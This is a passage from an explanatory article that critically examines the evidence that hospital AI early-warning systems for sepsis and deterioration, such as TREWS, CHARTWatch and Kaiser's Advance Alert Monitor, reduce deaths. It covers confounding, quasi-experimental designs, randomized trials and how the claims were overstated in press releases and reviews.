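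Henry and colleagues found that clinicians ordered antibiotics a median of 1.85 hours sooner, after adjustment, when they had confirmed the alert within three hours. This is weak evidence that TREWS sped up treatment, because clinicians who believe a patient has sepsis will order antibiotics sooner than those who do not, whatever led them to that belief.

The comparison group also includes patients whose alerts were answered. Of the 8,033 flagged patients with sepsis in the companion paper, 3,722 had no confirmation within three hours. Nobody had evaluated the alert by then in 2,090 of these cases, but in the other 1,632, or 44 percent, a clinician had answered promptly and judged that the patient did not have sepsis. The study of deaths therefore partly compares patients whose doctors recognized sepsis with patients whose doctors considered it and decided against it.

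Henry and colleagues examined 2,463 promptly evaluated alerts for patients who turned out to have sepsis and received a long course of antibiotics. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts. The table compares the risk of dismissal for patients with and without each feature, after adjustment for the others.

| Feature | Relative risk of a wrong dismissal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
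| Few typical signs of sepsis | 1.28 | 1.06–1.45 |
| Above-median severity of illness | 1.46 | 1.28–1.66 |
| Alert between 3 p.m. and 11 p.m. | 1.20 | 1.09–1.33 |
| Alert between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. | 1.19 | 1.07–1.36 |
| Patient over 70 | 0.69 | 0.60–0.75 |
| Emergency department clinician | 0.47 | 0.40–0.54 |
| Clinician had evaluated another alert in the past 30 days | 0.66 | 0.56–0.73 |

Severely ill patients are more likely to die no matter how quickly clinicians answer an alert. Evening and night shifts may have fewer staff for each patient, which could delay every part of care. Clinicians who regularly use the software may also be more attentive in other ways. Age alone would instead make confirmation look less beneficial than it is, because doctors were less likely to dismiss alerts for older patients, who have a higher risk of death.

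Researchers can adjust for the features in the table because the health record contains them, but they cannot adjust for a doctor's uncertainty about a confusing case unless someone wrote it down. In the following invented example, confirming an alert has no effect on survival. The risk of death is 10 percent for patients with a clear presentation and 25 percent for patients with an unclear one.

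| | Confirmed promptly | Not confirmed promptly |
|---|---|---|
| Clear presentation | 480 patients, 48 deaths | 200 patients, 20 deaths |
| Unclear presentation | 120 patients, 30 deaths | 200 patients, 50 deaths |
| All patients | 600 patients, 78 deaths | 400 patients, 70 deaths |
| Death rate | 13.0% | 17.5% |

The 4.5-point difference is almost the same as the unadjusted difference in the TREWS study, and it arises only because doctors confirm the easier cases. This is confounding by response, in which the features that lead a clinician to respond also affect whether the patient survives.

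Something similar seems to have happened in research on the sepsis bundle that US hospitals must report to Medicare. Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, reviewed the charts of 590 patients at four teaching hospitals. Of those who received the whole bundle on time, 11.9 percent died, compared with 16.1 percent of the others. But the others were also more likely to have no history of fever or chills, to need a bedside procedure, or to be unwell mainly because of another acute illness.

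Rhee and colleagues added these differences to their statistical model in stages. At first, complete care was associated with 40 percent lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.60). Adjusting for age, other illnesses and similar background features raised the odds ratio to 0.71. Adding severity raised it to 0.86, where a study that relied on the structured fields of the health record would have stopped. Adding the complications they had found by reading the charts raised it to 1.08, eliminating the apparent benefit.

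The final estimate is imprecise because only 81 patients died. Its confidence interval runs from 0.61 to 1.91, so the bundle could still have a benefit as large as the one claimed for TREWS. A much larger study, *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis* (Conlon, Seelye and colleagues, 2026), supports early treatment. It used symptoms that trained reviewers had collected from the charts of 29,647 patients at 67 Michigan hospitals. Patients with fever before arrival tended to receive antibiotics earlier, and those with stomach or bowel symptoms tended to receive them later. After adjustment for symptoms, severity and other illnesses, patients who received timely antibiotics were still less likely to die within 30 days.

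Conlon and colleagues' findings make it more plausible that an alert would save lives if it led to earlier antibiotics. But five groups of symptoms do not capture everything Rhee and colleagues found in the charts, such as a competing diagnosis or an urgent procedure. Neither study can show how often a TREWS alert caused the earlier treatment.

### How strong a hidden difference would need to be

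The E-value is a way to judge how easily an unmeasured confounder could explain a result. Suppose that some unrecorded feature is *a* times as common among patients with unconfirmed alerts as among those with confirmed ones, and that it multiplies the risk of death by *b*. The largest risk ratio it could create by itself is

*ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1).

The E-value is the answer when *a* and *b* are equal and just large enough to explain the whole result. For an observed risk ratio *R* above 1, it is

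E = *R* + √[*R*(*R* − 1)].

A relative reduction of 18.2 percent means patients with confirmed alerts had 0.818 times the risk of the others. Inverting this ratio gives *R* = 1 / 0.818 = 1.22, and an E-value of about 1.74. To explain the whole difference, the hidden feature would have to be at least 1.74 times as common in the unconfirmed group and multiply the risk of death by at least 1.74, beyond everything the researchers adjusted for. If the feature's link to either the unconfirmed group or death were weaker than this, its link to the other would have to be stronger.

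The lower end of the confidence interval in the abstract is a 9.4 percent reduction, which has an E-value of only 1.44. A confounder of that strength could make the result compatible with no effect.

Links of this size are common in sepsis. Among the intensive-care patients in *Septic patients without obvious signs of infection at baseline*, 40.8 percent of those with a vague presentation died within 28 days, compared with 26.9 percent of those with explicit signs of sepsis. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.18, which corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.65 at these death rates. Time to antibiotics did not predict death in the same analysis, so delayed treatment probably does not explain the whole difference.

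Suppose that vague presentations made up 40 percent of the unconfirmed TREWS group and 20 percent of the confirmed group, and that the researchers' adjustments had missed this. The bias would be 1.26 / 1.13, or about 1.12, and the estimated reduction in deaths would fall from 18 percent to about 9. Several such features together could eliminate the reduction. The formula gives a higher figure, (2 × 1.65) / (2 + 1.65 − 1) = 1.25, which is enough to account for the observed 1.22, but this is a maximum that a confounder reaches only if everyone in the unconfirmed group has it. Since the researchers did adjust for some aspects of presentation, the remaining bias from vague presentations is probably smaller than 1.12.

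With an E-value of 1.74, the result is therefore suggestive but fragile. The E-value also measures only sensitivity to confounding, not the bias from choosing patients by later events or the effect of having no patients treated without TREWS.

### No patients without TREWS

In the study of deaths, TREWS was switched on and had issued an alert for every patient in both groups. Going by the published percentages, about 1,126 of the 6,877 patients (16.4 percent) died. The benefit of TREWS to these patients is the difference between 16.4 percent and the share who would have died without it. Comparing confirmed with unconfirmed alerts cannot measure that share. If 16.4 percent would have died without TREWS, the benefit was zero, however large the difference in death rates between the two groups.

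This design can make a weakness of the system look like evidence that it works. If doctors are unconvinced by TREWS alerts in the most dangerous cases, those patients join the comparison group and raise its death rate. Confirming alerts then looks more beneficial, even though the system did not help the patients who needed it most.

Suppose, generously, that confirming the alert caused the whole adjusted difference of 3.3 points, and that no doctor would have recognized sepsis in these patients as quickly without TREWS. Confirmation would then have prevented about 139 deaths among 4,220 patients. Without it, about 1,265 of the 6,877 patients in the whole group would have died, so confirmation would have reduced deaths in that group by 11 percent, not 18. The reduction would probably be smaller still among all patients with sepsis, because many had antibiotics before the alert or never triggered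 one.

Before TREWS, staff at the hospital where Henry and colleagues conducted their interviews used a simpler alert that popped up when a patient met fixed criteria for inflammation and organ dysfunction. A claim that TREWS brought a benefit there would need evidence that it improved on the older alert, not only on having no alert.

The five hospitals started using TREWS at different times between April 2018 and May 2019, so for about a year some of them were treating patients without it. Comparing trends at hospitals with and without the system could have helped estimate how patients would have fared without it, but would have brought back some of the risk of surveillance bias the researchers wanted to avoid.

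### What the FDA cleared in 2026

Bayesian Health, a company founded by the Johns Hopkins computer scientist Suchi Saria, sells TREWS. The researchers disclosed in the companion paper that Saria, Katharine Henry and Johns Hopkins are entitled to revenue under a license agreement with the company, and that the university owns shares in it. Saria also holds shares. Grants from two private foundations and the US National Science Foundation paid for the research in that paper.

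The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received Bayesian Health's application for its "Sepsis Flagging Device" in March 2025 and cleared the device on April 30, 2026, according to the FDA database. The clearance (K250680) followed the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Here the existing product was Sepsis ImmunoScore, which makes a single prediction for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, whereas Bayesian Health's software monitors all adult patients continuously.

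The evidence in the FDA's summary (2026) concerns accuracy. Bayesian Health tested the software on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. A computer program first set aside the patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and physicians reviewed the rest and identified 233 cases. The software flagged 185 of them, a sensitivity of 79.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 74.2 to 84.6). Specificity was 89.5 percent.

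The company had set a target in advance that the lower end of the confidence interval exceed 80 percent for both sensitivity and specificity. Only specificity met it. The summary attributes the finding of equivalence to the "totality of device performance", including the accuracy of individual flags. Of 1,895 flags, 221 were correct, which is a positive predictive value of 11.7 percent, or between seven and eight false flags for each correct one. Of the 969 encounters with at least one flag, 185 (19 percent) involved sepsis.

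A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis. The sensitivity therefore includes patients flagged only after sepsis began, so it does not measure how much warning doctors received. The summary contains no results on deaths or on how quickly patients received treatment. The clearance is evidence that the software can identify many patients with sepsis, but it adds no evidence that TREWS saves lives.

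### How the claim changed

Bayesian Health (2026) announced the clearance on May 12 in a press release that also cited the *Nature Medicine* study. The company said that when clinicians act on its alerts in time, patients with sepsis are "18% less likely to die in the hospital". The comparison is with flagged patients whose alerts nobody promptly confirmed, but the statement doesn't say so, and a reader would naturally assume it is with patients in hospitals without the software. "Act on" also suggests treatment, although the researchers grouped patients by what clinicians had entered in the software.

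The press release describes the study as "spanning 764,707 patient encounters", including 17,538 with sepsis. The death rates come from 6,877 patients, fewer than one in 100 of those encounters. The 764,707 figure describes the study's setting, but citing it next to the 18 percent makes that estimate seem far more precise than it is. Saria went further in the same release, saying that "proactive, continuous monitoring saves lives."

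Journalists varied in how much of the original comparison they kept. Healthcare Dive explained that the study had compared patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts were not confirmed in that time, and then gave the company's version. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* repeated the 18 percent figure and the 764,000 encounters but left out the comparison group.

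Some academic writers had already described the association as an effect of the software. The 2025 review *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* states that introducing TREWS "led to" an 18.2 percent decrease in mortality "among patients who responded promptly to the alert". Clinicians, not patients, responded to the alerts, and the TREWS study did not measure the effect of introducing the system.

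In October 2026, Mirugwe called the TREWS study a "prospective multisite trial" that showed reduced sepsis mortality. The study was prospective and took place at several sites, but many readers will take "trial" to mean that the researchers assigned patients or hospitals to different groups, which they did not. Mirugwe also suggests that involving clinicians in the design was a major reason TREWS had better results than Epic's model. Clinicians may well have made TREWS easier to use, but the study did not establish that the system saved lives, so it cannot support an explanation of why it did.

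Other writers have described the result accurately in about as many words. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, also from 2026, reports that confirming an alert within three hours "was associated with" lower mortality. It adds that confounding remains possible because clinicians' responses were not randomized.

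## Stronger comparisons without randomization

Unlike the TREWS study, a better comparison includes patients who received no alerts, and who gets an alert doesn't depend on a clinician's judgment. It can depend instead on a fixed threshold, the ward a patient happens to enter, or a hospital's place in a launch schedule.

### Just above and just below the threshold

An alert threshold makes staff treat nearly identical patients differently. If software alerts staff at a score of 65, a patient whose score peaks at 65.1 sets off an alert and one whose score peaks at 64.9 does not, although the difference might be due to a slightly faster pulse. A regression discontinuity design compares patients just above the threshold with those just below it. It assumes that without the alert, the risk of a bad outcome would rise smoothly with the score, so a sudden drop in bad outcomes at 65 is evidence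 that the alert helped.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to the Epic Deterioration Index on four general medical wards at Stanford Hospital. When a patient's score reached 65, the software sent the nurse and physician an alert with instructions to meet, work through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. The alert did not require any particular treatment.

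Of the 9,938 patients on these wards, only 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold, and the main estimate comes from them. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation:

Y = a + τD + b(X − 65) + cD(X − 65) + error

Y is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 if not, X is the patient's highest score, and D is 1 for scores of 65 or more. The terms b and c allow a different slope on each side of the threshold, and τ is the gap between the two lines at 65. Patients closer to the threshold get more weight, so a patient with a score of 66 has a weight of 0.86 and one with a score of 71 has a weight of 0.14.

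The outcome was a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The estimated gap was −10.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, −20.1 to −0.8). Season, trends, changes in record-keeping and unrecorded features such as a confusing presentation cannot easily explain this gap, because they affect patients scoring 64 and 66 alike.

Gallo and colleagues also tested the assumption. Patients' ages and other illnesses did not change abruptly at a score of 65, and patients did not cluster on one side of the threshold, as they might if staff could influence the scores. The researchers then repeated the analysis on 1,731 patients whose scores the software had calculated without issuing alerts. There should have been no gap between these patients at the threshold, and the researchers found only a small one in the opposite direction, which chance could explain.

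The estimate is still imprecise. It indicated a benefit whichever range of scores the researchers used, but the confidence interval included zero when they used scores more than 9 points from the threshold. It also applies only to patients with scores near 65. Staff can probably see that a patient at 90 is in trouble, and a patient at 30 has little to gain from an alert. About 350 patients had peak scores between 65 and 72. If the 10.4-percentage-point reduction held for all of them, the alerts prevented about 36 escalations among nearly 10,000 patients, or 0.4 per 100.

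The comparison patients were also on the same wards, under the same nurses. If an alert draws a nurse away from a patient scoring 64 to one scoring 66, any harm to the first patient widens the gap in outcomes and is counted as a benefit. The silent test could not detect this because there were no alerts to redirect nurses. If training made staff more careful with everyone, patients on both sides of the threshold benefited, and the estimate is too low because the gap excludes that shared improvement.

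The outcome is also hard to interpret because two of its three parts are decisions by staff. A physician who has just discussed a patient with the nurse may see no need to call the rapid response team, so calls could fall while patients remained just as ill. At RWJBarnabas, by contrast, an increase in rapid response visits was offered as part of the evidence that its program worked.

Deaths were 0.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold, but the confidence interval, from 6.4 points lower to 5.6 points higher, is too wide to be informative. When the researchers added deaths to the combined outcome, the estimated reduction shrank to 7.0 points and was no longer statistically significant. This analysis used a slightly wider range of scores, which may explain the change. But the same pattern would also appear if some of the meetings led dying patients and their doctors to choose comfort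 care over intensive care. That may be good care, but it would reduce transfers without saving lives.

### Wards with silent alerts

Researchers can also run the software silently on some wards and send live alerts on others, applying the same threshold to both. Comparing the wards over the same months removes the effects of season and shared trends. This comparison assumes that, after adjustment, the patients and staff on the two sets of wards were alike.

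Mount Sinai's *Real-Time Machine Learning Alerts to Prevent Escalation of Care* (2024) describes a nonrandomized study of 2,740 patients on four wards in New York between July 2019 and March 2020. The software generated alerts on every ward but sent them only on the intervention wards, either to the patient's own team or to the rapid response team. Each patient's first ward determined their study group.

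The researchers expected fewer escalations of care with live alerts, but the rate was 12.3 per 1,000 patient-days with live alerts and 11.3 with silent ones. After adjustment, it was 43 percent higher with live alerts. Death in hospital or within 30 days, a secondary outcome, was less common in the live group (7 percent of patients) than in the silent group (9.3 percent), with an adjusted risk ratio of 0.76 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.58 to 0.99).

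A plausible explanation is that the alerts saved lives by getting patients into more intensive treatment sooner. Patients in the live group also received more orders for heart and circulation drugs. If this explanation is right, a fall in escalations, which counted as success at Stanford, could be a bad sign elsewhere. But the evidence for fewer deaths is weak, because the confidence interval almost reaches 1 and deaths were one of several secondary outcomes in a study whose main hypothesis failed.

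The adjustment is another reason for caution. The researchers gave more weight to patients whose recorded features were unusual for their group, to make the two groups resemble each other. This raised the ratio of escalation rates from 1.09 to 1.43. A shift that large suggests the wards had quite different patients, who may also have differed in ways the record did not capture. With only four wards, one excellent charge nurse could affect the result. The trial was also open-label, as Weissman (2024) notes in *Moving from in silico to in clinico evaluations of machine learning-based interventions*, so staff could know which wards had live alerts.

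### Difference-in-differences in Toronto

If wards differ in ways that stay constant, researchers can subtract those differences out. Difference-in-differences compares the change on a ward that gets a system with the change over the same period on a ward that does not:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A₀ and A₁ are the death rates on the ward with the system before and after its launch, and B₀ and B₁ are the rates on the comparison ward for the same periods. The method allows one ward to have sicker patients than the other, but it assumes that both death rates would have changed by the same amount without the system. This assumption is called parallel trends.

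St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto launched CHARTWatch, a deterioration model, on its general internal medicine ward in late 2020. Verma and colleagues' evaluation, published in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* in 2024, used cardiology, kidney and lung patients, whose units did not receive the alerts, as the comparison group. The SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises emergency medicine studies, gives the death rates, which exclude patients in palliative care.

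| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, with CHARTWatch | 2.1% | 1.6% | −0.5 points |
| Comparison units, without it | 2.1% | 1.9% | −0.2 points |

If general medicine had followed the same trend as the comparison units, its death rate would have fallen to 1.9 percent. The actual rate was 1.6 percent, so the difference-in-differences is −0.3 points, not −0.5. For 4,023 patients, the number treated after the launch, that is about 12 fewer deaths, rather than 20.

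Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) put the reduction at 26 percent in its headline. This is the adjusted before-and-after result for general medicine alone, a risk ratio of 0.74 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.00). The ratio for the comparison units was 0.89. Dividing 0.74 by 0.89 gives 0.83, a smaller reduction of 17 percent. If the two estimates are independent, the confidence interval for this result runs from roughly 0.52 to 1.32, so the data are compatible with anything from cutting the risk of death by about half to raising it by about a third.

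The parallel-trends assumption is also doubtful. The earlier period ran from November 2016 to June 2020 and the later one from November 2020 to June 2022, during the pandemic. The researchers excluded patients with COVID-19 or influenza, but the pandemic could still have changed who came to a general medicine ward more than it changed who came to a cardiology unit.

The counts in HospiMedica's *AI-Based System Reduces Risk of Unexpected Deaths in Hospitalized Patients* suggest that the patient population changed between the two periods. The system classified 1,656 of 9,626 general medicine patients (17 percent) as high-risk in the earlier period and 482 of 4,023 (12 percent) in the later one. The later patients may have been healthier, but the researchers calculated the earlier scores in retrospect, which could also have affected the counts. Their statistical weighting should have corrected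 for part of any difference between the two groups of patients.

The SGEM calls the half-percentage-point reduction "tiny" and calculates that the result would lose statistical significance if seven patients had had a different outcome. The second criticism is stronger, because preventing one death for every 200 admissions would be a large benefit for software if the effect were real. Four of the researchers co-invented CHARTWatch and may acquire shares in the company that bought it.

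### Nineteen launches at Kaiser Permanente

A comparison is stronger when many hospitals launch a model on different dates, because a coincidence such as a mild winter is less likely to line up with every launch. Kaiser Permanente tested its Advance Alert Monitor at two of its 21 hospitals in Northern California, then introduced it at the other 19 between August 2016 and January 2019. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) reported the results from those 19 hospitals.

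The model calculates a score every hour and issues an alert when a patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reaches 8 percent. At that threshold, it issues about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches 49 percent of deteriorations. The alerts are hidden from ward staff to prevent alert fatigue. Instead, a specially trained nurse working remotely reads the chart and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the physician. The physician may start urgent treatment, move the patient to intensive care or ask for a palliative care consultation. The remote nurse then monitors the patient and checks that staff follow the procedure.

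The researchers compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient reached the threshold after the local launch with 28,462 in which a patient reached it before the launch, according to scores calculated in retrospect. The statistical model was, in simplified form,

log(risk of death) = hospital + trend + β × system active + patient's features

The hospital term removes stable differences between hospitals, and the trend term removes changes that all of them shared. The remaining assumption is that nothing else changed a hospital's death rate around the time it launched the system. The comparison was only partly concurrent, because it included the year before the first launch, when none of the 19 hospitals had the system.

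Before adjustment, 15.8 percent of flagged patients died within 30 days with the system and 20.4 percent without it. The adjusted risk ratio was 0.84 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.78 to 0.90). The researchers estimated that the program prevented 3.0 deaths per 1,000 patients on the wards it covered. They also estimated that it would prevent 520 deaths a year among about 153,000 hospitalizations, although 3.0 per 1,000 would give about 460. Both annual figures are projections for a full year with every hospital taking part.

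This is the most persuasive result described so far. The researchers also looked for harm to patients who had not set off an alert, which few others have done. The risk ratio for death in this group was 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02). Even the upper end of that interval would mean about 0.8 additional deaths per 1,000 patients on those wards, well below the estimated benefit. This finding also makes it less likely that a general improvement in care explains the benefit, because such an improvement should have helped unflagged patients too.

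But the launch order was mostly based on practical considerations, and only the sequence of the first three hospitals was random. A hospital that was ready to launch may also have been improving in other ways.

Another problem is that, in the published counts, all 19 hospitals had more flagged patients per month after launch than before, about 25 percent more overall. As a result, deaths among flagged patients fell much less than the death rate. If each hospital had kept its earlier death rate and monthly number of flagged patients, about 2,600 flagged patients would have died in the months after launch. About 2,450 died, a reduction of 7 percent, while the raw death rate fell by 23 percent.

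One possible reason is that the researchers identified flagged patients differently before and after a launch. Before it, patients could qualify only through a recalculated score, but afterward they could also qualify through a live alert, which may have added milder cases. But flagged patients were about equally ill on admission in both groups, and the researchers adjusted for the score at the first alert. Hospitals may also have admitted more patients, or sicker ones, in which case the death rate is the better measure. The true benefit could therefore be close to the reported one or much smaller.

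It is also unclear how the program prevented deaths. The researchers found no clinically significant differences in treatments, in how often staff measured vital signs, or in patients' instructions about resuscitation. They could not determine exactly what clinicians did after each alert, so they may have failed to detect earlier or better-chosen treatment. Escobar acknowledges that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could explain the improvement.

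### A Korean trial without a comparison ward

In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) grouped patients by whether staff responded to an alert, much as the TREWS researchers had. The paper is labeled a "non-randomized controlled trial", but its design differs from Mount Sinai's.

DeepCARS is software that estimates the risk of cardiac arrest from four vital signs. At Inha University Hospital in 2023, it issued alerts in 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 of the admissions with alerts, and 15 of these (1.06 percent) involved a cardiac arrest on the ward. The researchers called the other 1,497 "usual care", and 31 of those (2.07 percent) involved a cardiac arrest on the ward. The adjusted risk ratio was 0.54.

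The hospital's rapid response team worked only on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. Park and colleagues note that many patients in the usual care group arrived outside those hours, when fewer staff were on duty. They also lacked data on other illnesses, which they had intended to collect.

The 24-hour window may create a further bias. Suppose two patients set off alerts at noon, and a doctor plans to see both at three o'clock. One has a cardiac arrest at two. Nobody had responded by then, so that patient may count as usual care, while the other patient counts in the response group. The response group would then have fewer arrests even if the doctor's visit did nothing. Epidemiologists call this immortal-time bias, because patients have to survive long enough to enter the response group.

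The researchers report an E-value of 3.11, much higher than the 1.74 for TREWS. But a high E-value does not rule out immortal-time bias, and the E-value for the confidence limit closest to no effect is only 1.54. Some of the researchers are also employees of VUNO, which makes DeepCARS. Because the study has no comparison group treated without the software, it offers little evidence that DeepCARS prevented cardiac arrests.

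### The model and the team

The designs used at Stanford, Mount Sinai, Toronto and Kaiser can each remove some confounding, but none separates the effect of the software from the effect of people's responses to it. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of this kind and describes what they evaluate as a "model-plus-workflow package", which includes who receives the output and how they are supposed to respond.

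Kaiser's package was expensive. Besides the remote nurses, each participating hospital had rapid response nurses on duty day and night who had no regular patients. These nurses might have saved lives even if they had been responding to a much simpler score. To isolate the model's contribution, Kaiser would have had to give the comparison hospitals the same nurses and a simpler score.

This concern applies to the Stanford result. Edelson and colleagues found that, at the high-risk thresholds, the Epic index gave a median warning of one hour, while the simpler National Early Warning Score gave eight. If Stanford's meetings between nurses and physicians did prevent escalations, the simpler score might have prompted those meetings just as well.

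Hospitals often make other changes when they introduce the software. In *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues (2023) found that none of the trials they assessed had controlled for special training, new care protocols or staff involvement in designing the system. They rated the risk of bias as moderate for the Kaiser study and serious for an earlier report of the Mount Sinai study.

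The combined effect may be all that matters to Kaiser's managers, since they were deciding whether to run the whole program. But Kaiser spread the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals, and Escobar warns that many other hospitals may not be able to do the same.

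## What randomized trials have found

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign patients or wards to get live alerts or not. If the groups are large enough, they should be alike in every other way, including features nobody recorded, so the alerts are the most likely cause of any later difference in deaths. Most trials of sepsis alerts have been too small to show whether the alerts save lives. Two much larger trials, SCREEN and CONCERN, reported fewer deaths, but both results depend heavily on how the researchers analyzed the data.

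### Similar estimates, different certainty

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* reports a 19 percent lower risk of death with alert systems (risk ratio 0.81; 95 percent confidence interval, 0.71 to 0.91). One table in the article misprints the ratio as 0.71. The result is an average over 18 studies that gives more weight to the more precise ones. Only one of the 22 studies in the review was randomized, with 598 of the 19,580 patients, and many of the others compared patients from different years. The reviewers rated 16 of the 22 studies as having a low risk of bias, which in their rating system is supposed to mean comparable to a well-run randomized trial. That is too generous for a before-and-after comparison.

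Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, pooled only randomized trials, seven in all, with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds ratio for death was 0.84 (0.60 to 1.18). They rated the strength of this evidence as low and concluded that it does not justify recommending sepsis screening, which the international guideline recommends.

A third review, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), covers 30 nonrandomized studies and six randomized trials. The last column of the table shows what each result would mean for a group in which 15 of every 100 patients would die without alerts.

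| Review and type of study | Ratio for death (95% interval) | Deaths per 100, instead of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| *Sepsis Alert Systems*, nearly all nonrandomized | 0.81 (0.71–0.91) | 12.2 (10.7–13.7) |
| Zhang and colleagues, nonrandomized | 0.69 (0.59–0.80) | 10.4 (8.9–12.0) |
| Zhang and colleagues, randomized | 0.85 (0.61–1.17) | 12.8 (9.2–17.6) |
| Ein Alshaeba and colleagues, randomized | 0.84 (0.60–1.18) | 12.9 (9.6–17.2) |

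The similarity between 0.81 and 0.84 is weak evidence that either is right, because the randomized estimate is compatible with anything from five fewer deaths per 100 patients to two more, a range that would fit almost any result from the weaker studies. The trials also don't show that the weaker studies exaggerate the benefit, since chance could easily produce the gap between 0.69 and 0.85 in Zhang and colleagues' review.

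Zhang and colleagues also combined the two kinds of evidence in a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior estimate and updates it with new data. They used the nonrandomized studies as the prior, added the trials, and arrived at a risk ratio of 0.71 (0.62 to 0.81). They say this partly overcame the bias in the nonrandomized studies, but a simple calculation suggests otherwise. If each estimate counts in proportion to its precision, the nonrandomized studies get about 82 percent of the weight:

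log(risk ratio) = 0.82 × log(0.69) + 0.18 × log(0.85)

This gives 0.72, almost exactly the published answer. Any bias in the nonrandomized studies therefore passes nearly undiluted into the combined result.

The same review found a larger reduction in deaths with machine learning (risk ratio 0.56) than with simple rules (0.73), but this is weak evidence that a more sophisticated model saves more lives. Only four of the 36 studies tested machine learning, and only one of those, with 142 patients, was randomized. The reviewers also classed the 598-patient trial as a test of a rule, although its alerts came from a logistic regression model much like the others.

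The emergency-department review found that electronic alerts reduced deaths (risk ratio 0.78), while manual alerts, such as an announcement to the department, had no statistically significant effect (risk ratio 0.86). This gives little reason to think electronic alerts work better, because the difference between the two ratios could easily be due to chance.

### How many patients a trial needs

The trials are imprecise because deaths are fairly rare and the plausible benefit is small. Suppose that 15 percent of patients with sepsis die under ordinary care and that alerts reduce this to 13 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial needs this many patients in each group:

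n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial would need about 4,700 patients in each arm, or 9,400 in all, to reliably detect a fall in the outcome rate from 15 to 13 percent. The largest of the six trials in Zhang and colleagues' review had 1,123. Even the seven pooled trials, with 3,409 patients, would have only about a 40 percent chance of detecting that fall. These trials were therefore likely to produce a nonsignificant result whether or not alerts work.

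Trials must be far larger to detect changes in rarer outcomes. Cardiac arrests occur in 1.2 to 10 of every 1,000 admissions, according to *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, the protocol for a trial of an AI alert. Researchers would need about 70,000 patients in each group to detect a fall from 5 to 4 per 1,000.

These figures assume that chance assigns each patient separately. In a cluster-randomized trial it assigns whole wards or hospitals, and patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes because they share nurses, doctors and types of illness. Each additional patient from a ward then provides less new information. The required number grows by a factor of

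1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike they are. With 100 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is almost 2, and 4,700 patients per group become about 9,400. MERIT, the Australian trial of medical emergency teams, faced this problem with only 23 hospitals.

Small trials can also exaggerate benefits. In 2017, Shimabukuro and colleagues published a trial of a machine-learning algorithm in 142 intensive care patients. In the group with ordinary care, 21.3 percent of patients died, compared with 9.0 percent in the group with the algorithm. With so few patients, the difference had to be about 12 percentage points to reach statistical significance. If the true benefit were two points, a trial of this size would usually miss it, and any significant benefit it found would be overstated sixfold. One more death in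 the algorithm group would have made the result nonsignificant by a standard two-sided test.

### SCREEN: a benefit that appears after adjustment

SCREEN is by far the largest of the randomized sepsis-alert trials described here. It ran from October 2019 to July 2021 on the wards of five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, and its analysis covers 60,055 patients. The alert fired when a patient had at least two of three warning signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. It used no machine learning. On wards with live alerts, a message appeared in the health record and on a device that the charge nurse carried. On the other wards, the same software ran without alerting staff.

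The researchers' expectations are on record in Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*. In the hospitals' earlier data, 18.3 percent of ward patients met the alert criteria, and 8.16 percent of those patients died. The researchers assumed that 90 percent of these deaths were among patients with sepsis, and that early treatment would prevent half of them. The expected benefit was therefore

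0.183 × 0.0816 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.0067,

or 0.67 percentage points, which would take mortality from 3.13 to 2.46 percent. Halving deaths from sepsis with a pop-up message is a very optimistic target, and a trial designed around it can miss a more ordinary benefit.

Detecting this difference would have taken about 19,000 patients if they had been randomized individually. But the trial randomized wards, and death rates varied greatly between them, with an estimated intracluster correlation of 0.22. With 1,450 patients per ward and half the wards permanently without alerts, the trial would have needed about six million patients. The researchers instead chose a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward starts without live alerts and later gets them, so that each ward also serves as its own comparison. This reduced the target to 65,250 patients. The 45 wards switched to live alerts in random order,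 five every two or three months.

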